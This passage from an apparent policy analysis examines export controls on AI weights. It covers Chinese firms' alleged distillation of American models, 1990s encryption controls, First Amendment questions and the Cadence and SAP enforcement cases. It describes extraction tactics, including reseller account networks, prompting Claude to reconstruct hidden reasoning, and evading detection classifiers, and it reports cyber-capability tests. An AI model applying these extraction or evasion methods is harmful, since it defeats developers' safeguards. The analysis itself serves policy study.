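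Export controls on weights would also apply to people who handle a stolen model after the theft. US export rules forbid anyone to store, use, transfer or service a controlled item while knowing that someone exported it illegally. If weights were controlled, a cloud company that knowingly hosted a stolen model could be punished even if it had no part in the theft. This would make a stolen model hard to sell openly or to run on rented American-owned servers, but it would do much less to stop a state laboratory from secretly running the model on its own chips.

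## Distillation of American models by Chinese companies, 2025 to 2026

Controls on weights do not cover distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Since early 2025, American developers and then the US government have accused a growing number of Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. How much distillation weakens the controls depends on how much of the stronger model's ability another model can learn from its answers.

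### What a student model learns

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google popularised the term "distillation" in 2015. In their method, a weaker "student" model learns to reproduce a stronger "teacher" model's probabilities as well as its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

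L = (1 − α) · H(y, q) + α · T² · H(p_T, q_T)

Here y is the correct token and q is the student's set of probabilities. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ, which for a given a is smallest when b matches it. The first term is therefore smallest when the student gives the correct token a probability of 1, and the second when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, p. α sets the relative weight of the two terms. T is a temperature that divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the student learns more from the tokens to which the teacher gave low probabilities. The factor T² keeps the second term from losing influence as T rises.

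Suppose a teacher model, given a list of symptoms, assigns a probability of 60% to "influenza", 30% to "pneumonia" and 10% to "malaria". A student model trained on those probabilities learns from one example that malaria is unlikely but possible. An API customer normally sees only one word sampled from those probabilities, and would have to submit the question about a hundred times to estimate malaria's 10% to within roughly three percentage points.

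An outsider therefore uses a simpler loss, which rewards the student for finding the teacher's text likely:

L_text = −Σₜ log q(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. With unlimited samples, the outsider's student would match the teacher's probabilities (at T = 1) on the prompts the outsider used. But samples cost money, and each token provides only one draw from the teacher's probabilities rather than the full set.

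Neither method transfers the teacher's weights, and the student learns little about subjects the distiller didn't ask the teacher about. It may not learn the teacher's refusals either. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that distilled models often lose their teachers' safety training. The distiller also needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it.

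*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model.

Besides training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, outsiders can, as CNAS explains, have the stronger model write practice problems, remove errors from their data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at a task. Grading could in principle let the weaker model surpass the stronger one, because the weaker model finds its own solutions and the grades determine which ones it learns to repeat.

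### The accusations

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence". Just Security, an online law journal, reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. None of these early claims included figures that outsiders could check.

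Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought | What linked it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
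| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's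 release.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. Of the three companies, DeepSeek was responsible for about 1% of the exchanges and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. At the same average length, DeepSeek's share would be 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax's would be many times larger than that set.

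OpenAI and Google made similar accusations that month, though Google named no companies. In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) reports that on 22 July he accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

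On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 and that Moonshot alone had drawn on 18 American models. They thought Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

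The companies that made the first accusations compete with those they accuse and would benefit from sanctions on cheap Chinese rivals. Anthropic has also long lobbied for export controls. The government's advisory is only partly independent of these companies, since the agencies presumably got much of their information about traffic to American models from them.

In a November 2026 investigation, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Because these documents come from the Chinese side, they are good evidence that Chinese developers train on American models'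 outputs, but they provide no evidence of the fraudulent accounts, which people would be unlikely to describe in a published paper.

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. China's embassy called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. But in private, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

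The officials were right that distillation is standard. American developers routinely distil their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for distilling its models with permission. The US government's position on training data also looks inconsistent. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) points out that a week before the September advisory, the Justice Department had told a court that training AI on copyrighted text without a licence is fair use. The fraudulent accounts are a separate matter, because an American company that bought access under false names would also be breaking the rules.

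### Why the law on weights does not reach it

Distillation doesn't transfer weights, so there is no export to license unless API access itself counts as one. That was the assumption behind the June 2026 order to Anthropic.

Another possibility is that the answers are controlled. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some already are, because US law defines controlled technology by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers, and each produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. Under this argument, the developer is the exporter and could be liable for a civil violation even if a user tricked the model. The exclusion for published information may not apply, because an answer written for one customer is not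 automatically "published".

This argument covers a model that explains how to build a missile guidance system. It doesn't obviously cover millions of answers about programming and data analysis, which distillers mostly want. Someone could argue that a large set of these answers is technology for developing an advanced model, but the 2025 rule listed the weights of such models, not the text used to train them.

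The remaining legal options are claims for breach of contract and fraud. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, but in practice the remedy for a breach is often to close the account. CNAS thinks that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access, both federal crimes. But it is hard to find a defendant within reach of US courts. When Microsoft sued the operators of one service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, the people it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom.

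Congress has considered a more specific law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 22 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it, the bill would direct the State Department to assess which foreign entities are extracting American models' abilities and publish a list of them. Those entities could then face sanctions and placement on the Entity List. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates the cost at $35 million up to 2031. The bill had evidently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it. A separate bipartisan bill would have a federal agency write guidance for companies, according to CyberScoop's October article *Bipartisan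 bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

Critics of H.R. 8283 object that it relies too heavily on breaches of companies' terms of service. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) explains in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that these are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the law to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and require the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, would set the same limit. He favours sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but thinks a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

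If API access is not an export, an American company might still be free to serve a distiller placed on the Entity List. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency powers, first to forbid such services to the resellers' Chinese customers and later, if those companies persist, to impose full blocking sanctions on them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from some of the accused companies on their cloud platforms. Sanctions could end that business, but they would not remove copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

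### What the countermeasures achieve

The obvious defence is to check accounts, but resellers have learned to keep operating despite bans. CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. The top reseller of access to Claude had completed more than 50,000 transactions. Developers also can't see all the use of their models. Some customers may reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, and Amazon promises not to share its customers' prompts and answers with the companies that make the models.

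Developers can also hide a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and a student model learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. Several American companies therefore show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Distillers have tried to get around this. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign.

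A third approach is to leave the reasoning visible but make it worse training material. According to MeriTalk, the US agencies recommended in their September advisory that companies subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. Subtle changes are hard to make. Hartman and colleagues show that one earlier method, antidistillation sampling, filled the reasoning with nonsense words and repetition, and that another changed the subject abruptly. A distiller can filter out such text or ask again, and honest customers get worse service.

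The paper's own method deletes a few sentences that strongly shape the rest of the teacher model's reasoning, such as plans and second thoughts, and leaves the final answer unchanged. Student models trained on the edited text learned less than those trained on the original. But the teachers in these experiments had 7 billion and 12 billion parameters and the students at most 3 billion, far fewer than the models in dispute have. Because the method leaves final answers intact, it would do little against a distiller who uses the teacher to grade a student's work.

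Anthropic has reported the largest measured effect. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this reduction is in tokens of Claude's reasoning, which the safeguards make harder to access. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of the classifiers that detect distillation below 0.1%. That could still mean up to a thousand wrongly flagged requests per million legitimate ones, and customers may have to pay for blocked requests.

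A 90% cut from Lambert's estimate for the campaigns reported in February would leave 15 to 40 billion tokens, more than twice DeepSeek's entire fine-tuning set for R1, while a 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, less than that set. Anthropic can also measure only the distillation it detects, so a campaign that moved to better-disguised accounts would appear as a reduction. Distillers may have moved to other American models as well. Even so, nobody managed to reduce extraction this much with LLaMA's leaked weights, and here the technique was already well known. Distillation depends on continuing access to the model, which the developer can restrict at any time.

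### Kimi K3 as a test

If distillation defeated controls completely, a student model would be about as capable as its teacher. Kimi K3 offers a rough test, because the US government says that Moonshot built it partly by distilling Fable. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, government bodies that test AI models, examined Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

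The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. The highest step is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker take over the target. The second test is a simulated company network in which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table also includes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking before K3. Its code-execution result comes from The Decoder, and the American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

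| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 made partial progress on many vulnerabilities but never took over a target. In the network test, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest American models. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

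The comparison has several weaknesses. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so ordinary customers would get less out of them. The institutes also ran only a few tests on K3. The results cover only hacking, and Moonshot may have cared more about other skills. Nobody outside the company knows how much of K3's training data came from American models.

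The gap in hacking ability may also be large because the American models available to customers refuse many requests to develop attacks, which may make it hard for a distiller to collect good examples. If so, safeguards against misuse also protect against distillation, but only of the abilities they cover. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, of distilling American models' hacking skills, which suggests that this protection is incomplete.

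Even with these caveats, the results suggest that stealing a model gains far more than distilling it, so a control on weights still protects an American advantage. A spy who copied the best American model's weights would get a model that could take over about half of the targets on ExploitBench, and the spy could remove its safeguards. Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, but its own model could not take over any of the targets.

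The gap between open and closed models doesn't protect the abilities that distillation does copy, and these can spread further than a stolen file held by a spy. A criminal group without the skill or money to distil a model can download K3's published weights, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests. The gap also may not last. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) that the UK institute had found the gap in hacking ability shrinking this year.

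### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fedasiuk, who wants distillers punished, agrees with them. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its training method, and regards Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating AI agents as the company's own. He concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

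CNAS argues that technically skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to such trouble if distillation wasn't worthwhile. This is persuasive, but distillation could be worth its price even if it contributes only modestly, because buying answers is cheap compared with training a frontier model. CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and the Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned about dependence on more advanced developers. Both remarks suggest that the practice is common and that some Chinese experts think it matters, but neither indicates how much it contributes.

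Properly measuring how much distillation helped a Chinese model would require training it twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag on abstract puzzles. This pattern would be expected if they had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if Chinese companies had concentrated on the skills that customers pay for.

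Anthropic's October changes may provide better evidence. If distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress, companies that relied heavily on Claude's reasoning should start to fall behind, unless they can get similar material from another American model. If they keep pace without either, the US government has probably overestimated how much they needed it.

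## Encryption software in the 1990s

Critics who say that export controls cannot stop software usually cite encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. CEPA notes that the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, presents the American controls of the 1990s as a warning for AI. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone sending an encryption program abroad needed a State Department licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for military exports. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications.

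### PGP on the internet and in print

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A friend copied it to the internet, according to The Independent, and it became widely available there. Federal prosecutors began investigating in 1993. The Los Angeles Times (1994) compared the government's attempt to control such programs to "picking up a bead of mercury with your bare hands".

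Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without charging anyone. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) notes that Zimmermann had maintained throughout that he did not put PGP on the internet himself. The prosecutor, William Keane, refused to give reasons, and McCullagh (1996), in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*, quotes him warning "against concluding the Internet is now free for export". The outcome therefore doesn't prove that a prosecution would have failed. One likely difficulty is that a person who posts a file on an American bulletin board sends nothing abroad, because foreign readers fetch it themselves. New rules in December 1996 addressed this by treating an internet posting of encryption software as an export unless the person took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad.

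PGP's supporters found a way to export it openly. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the text that programmers write and read, as a book. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, admitted that it was mostly "boring source code" and gave civil liberties reasons for printing it. A mathematician in Bremen then rebuilt the program by scanning the pages. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, reported that international distributors seemed to ignore a warning in the book's foreword that it might not be exportable.

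The December 1996 export rules exempted printed source code but covered the same text on a floppy disk. In June 1997, PGP's new version was published as 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages of code, and activists took them to Norway to scan, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. About 80 volunteers proofread the scanned text, according to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), a post to a cryptography mailing list. The exporters relied on the exemption and got a working program, although the government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan.

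### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest US export rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn any input into a short code that is very hard to reverse, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of one. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the program and, at first, his academic paper about it. He sued in February 1995.

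Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that ITAR's licensing of encryption was unconstitutional. By then President Clinton had moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department wrote similar requirements into the EAR, and Patel ruled against those too. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges agreed with her. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a rule that people must get official permission before speaking, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional.

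Fletcher objected above all to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds of national security or foreign policy, without any more specific criteria. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Supreme Court precedent requires a short, fixed deadline and prompt judicial review for such schemes. Fletcher expressed no opinion about object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because Bernstein's case didn't involve any. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought exporting encryption code was conduct, not speech, because people overwhelmingly want the code for what it does.

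The Ninth Circuit's decision, the most famous ruling that code is speech, is not binding on any court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 Patel held that Bernstein had no standing to challenge the new ones.

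A less famous ruling, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials had told him he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper, but that the electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled code. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that national security can outweigh that protection. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the government's latest rules.

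### Why the controls gave way

Prevention failed because too many people could write encryption software. The mathematics was in published journals, a student could turn it into a few pages of code, and the program ran on an ordinary home computer. Stopping one author did not stop the others, many of whom were outside the United States. The EAR exempted most software that was publicly available or that foreigners could already get elsewhere, but neither exemption applied to encryption. By 1996 American companies were complaining that rivals already sold packages like PGP.

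The export of PGP was easy to detect because the program was on public bulletin boards, but by then nobody could recall the copies. The government could punish those responsible only when it could identify them and they were within its reach. It found one programmer in violation for posting an encryption program, and Junger said that he had censored his own work for fear of the rules. Both were Americans acting under their own names, and the controls were not meant to stop people like them.

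The government relaxed the controls in stages. From 1997 it let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. In January 2000 it allowed retail products with keys of any length to go to most countries after a technical review, and let programmers post source code online if they notified the government. It did this partly because PGP had spread, but also because American companies feared losing sales to foreign competitors and Bernstein's case could have overturned the rules entirely. CEPA quotes a judgement that there was "little evidence" the controls had been achieving their stated goals.

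### Weak encryption for export

The controls did affect commercial products. An activist could post a program and have nothing more to do with it, but a software company had offices, customers and a reputation to protect, so it applied for licences and built what the government would approve. For much of the 1990s, this meant "export-grade" encryption with a 40-bit key. Netscape made a version of its popular web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

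A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second could try them all in under 13 days, and an intelligence agency could do it much faster. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to break a Netscape session encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many, too many for anyone to search.

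For several years, the controls kept strong encryption out of software that millions of foreigners used by default. This probably helped American intelligence, since most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. The controls did not stop careful criminals or foreign ministries, who could obtain stronger encryption. They also made ordinary people less safe, even after the rules had ended. In 2015 researchers described an attack, FREAK, that tricked browsers into using weak export-grade keys, which many websites still accepted.

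### Encryption rules today

Encryption is still on the US control list, with software mostly under code 5D002, but exporters rarely need an individual licence. License Exception ENC lets a company classify most products itself, export them immediately and send BIS a yearly report. For more sensitive items, such as some chips, programming toolkits and high-capacity network equipment, the company must submit a classification request and generally wait 30 days. It must also report sales of some of these items twice a year. BIS requires licences to sell the most sensitive ones to government customers in many countries, and the exception doesn't cover Iran or North Korea.

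Mass-market products such as phones and browsers fall under a less restrictive export classification. Published source code is largely free of controls. Since 2021, developers have had to notify BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published.

These rules work because they require much less than the old ones. The government learns who is selling what and can still refuse particular customers, but it doesn't try to keep strong encryption from foreigners in general. The rules are a good precedent for making AI companies classify and report their exports, but a poor one for keeping a model out of China.

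### How far the comparison holds for weights

Published model weights are in much the same position as PGP. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Unpublished weights are different, partly because few people hold them. When BIS proposed reporting requirements in 2024 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it estimated that only a small number of firms had such models, according to CEPA. A regulator could visit all of those firms, which was never possible with the people who wrote encryption software.

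A substitute for a frontier model is also far more expensive than a substitute for a cipher. Anyone who understood the published mathematics could write a cipher, but a rival who understands how a frontier model works must still pay to train one. A foreign cipher could also be just as good as an American one. PGP itself came to rely on IDEA, a cipher developed in Zurich with a 128-bit key. AI models vary in how capable they are, and in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

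That gap could close. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, officials must consider several factors before controlling an emerging technology, namely its development abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues on this basis that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The argument is strong for models that foreign developers can already match, but not for a model that is a year ahead of theirs.

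A frontier model also needs a cluster of chips, whereas PGP needed only a home computer. This difference is smaller than it first appears because companies and states can rent a cluster cheaply, so controls on chips would mainly restrict large-scale use.

Cryptographers publish their work because other people's failed attempts to break a cipher are the best evidence that it is secure, so the controls put the government in conflict with the people who had the code. Developers of closed models, by contrast, want to keep their weights secret anyway. Exporting weights in printed books, as was done with encryption code, would also be impractical. At a thousand weights to a page, the largest of Meta's original LLaMA models would fill 65 million pages, and Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 billion.

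The two cases look most alike in their politics. Companies complained in the 1990s that controls sent business to foreign competitors, and they made similar complaints while the Biden administration was preparing its rule on weights. Meta said that controls would make America lose its chance to set global standards, and Microsoft and Google warned about how restricting open models would affect international collaboration. A control on weights could fail in the same way, if companies persuaded a government to drop it while the weights were still secure.

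### Whether weights are speech

No US court has settled whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Lawfare, 28 October), Vagle (2026) considers the answer unclear but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued after the June 2026 order to Anthropic that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns as the old restrictions on encryption.

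The main argument against First Amendment protection for weights is that nobody can read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, contrasts a few lines of Python, which a programmer can follow, with a list of billions of numbers that means nothing even to an expert until a computer runs it. On this view, weights resemble the object code that the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. The fact that people could learn from weights isn't enough to protect them, because people can also learn how padlocks work by studying one. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when someone distributes weights to protest regulation, though he thinks the government could often still win such a case. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also stops short of denying weights all protection.

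Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that people can't read the pits on a compact disc either, yet the law protects the music. He regards a language model's weights as data representing a large body of human speech that the developer chose and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court protected the curation of other people's speech in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, also relies on that case to defend developers' choices of training data and guardrails.

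Paradis is right that unreadability alone can't settle whether the First Amendment protects weights. The comparison with a disc is weaker, since a disc plays back what a musician recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody wrote or chose. Paradis would also give weights more protection than algorithms, whereas *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

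Even if weights are speech, the First Amendment objection is stronger for some developers than for others. Bernstein wanted to publish, and the government would not let him without a licence. A company that copies secret weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt isn't addressing anyone. Developers who want to publish their weights have the best claim, but the EAR already excludes published weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes that exclusion as codifying First Amendment values. A law that required permission before publication would face a much stronger First Amendment challenge.

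If a court treated weights as speech, the legality of a control could depend partly on whether it can be enforced. The Sixth Circuit held that a government restricting code for what it does must show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". A control that plainly failed to keep weights from anyone would be hard to defend under that test. A licensing rule for weights could also share one of the procedural defects that Fletcher found in the encryption rules, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review.

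## Penalties for exporting technical data and chip-design software

The government can enforce export controls against developers of closed-weight models, as it could against the software companies that obeyed the encryption controls of the 1990s. The United States has punished several organisations, or people working in them, for sending controlled software or data to foreigners without a licence. Legal documents from three of these cases explain in detail how the transfers were discovered. In all three, the authorities acted after the transfers had begun and relied heavily on records the exporter had kept.

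### Chip-design tools for a Chinese military university

Cadence Design Systems, a San Jose company, sells software and hardware for designing computer chips. In February 2015 BIS put a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List. The university had used American components in supercomputers that US officials believed were simulating nuclear explosions. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff to warn that sales to the university would now need licences.

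Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) with the company counts at least 56 illegal exports by September 2020, worth $45.3 million. Of these, 32 were sales or loans of hardware and 24 were sales of software or chip designs. Employees emailed licence keys to university addresses, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's own portals. In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

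Cadence's compliance staff discovered the sales after BIS changed its rules on military customers in 2020, which prompted them to review the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files listed contacts with university email addresses and hardware installed on the university's campus. Cadence stopped selling to CSCC that September, about five years after the illegal sales began. It then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a chip company that some Cadence employees regarded as the same customer, and supplied Phytium with software and designs until February 2021.

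That month BIS sent Cadence a subpoena. The statement of facts doesn't explain what prompted it, so a tip or intelligence may have contributed. Cadence received a grand jury subpoena in November 2023 and pleaded guilty in July 2025.

Cadence agreed to a $72.5 million criminal fine, forfeiture of $45.3 million and three years' probation. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a $95 million penalty, according to its *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). Because these penalties overlapped, the Department of Justice put the total at just over $140 million. Cadence received a 20% reduction in its criminal fine for cooperating and improving its compliance, but no credit for disclosure. It dismissed two of the employees involved, both of whom lived in China.

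### Software downloads and cloud access from Iran

The German company SAP sells business software, and US export rules apply to many of its products because they contain American technology. The Department of Justice (2021) counted 25,354 downloads of SAP software, upgrades and patches by users in Iran between 2010 and 2017. Nearly all went to 14 front companies that had bought the software through SAP's resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia. Customers with operations in Iran, mostly multinational companies, made the other 720 downloads. About 2,360 people in Iran also used cloud services run by US companies that SAP had bought.

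SAP's internal auditors warned in 2006 that the company did not check which countries its software was going to, and recommended tools to do so. Audits in 2007, 2010 and 2014 found that the problem remained, and the executive board heard about it in 2010, according to the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC, 2021). The contractor that delivered some of SAP's downloads had been able to screen users by location for years but did so only intermittently. SAP began blocking downloads from embargoed countries in July 2015.

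From 2011, whistleblowers also told SAP that resellers were supplying Iranian front companies. SAP did not investigate properly, although some resellers advertised their Iranian connections on their websites. In September 2017, SAP reported itself to the Justice Department and the Treasury, and late that year it inspected the resellers and confirmed the sales. Its records of users' IP addresses confirmed the downloads.

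In April 2021 SAP agreed to give up the $5.14 million it had earned from the violations. It also paid the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) $3.29 million and promised three audits over three years, according to the bureau's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). OFAC settled for $2.1 million, against a legal maximum of $56 million, but SAP owed nothing extra because OFAC counted the other payments towards that sum. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute. By then SAP had spent more than $27 million on better compliance.

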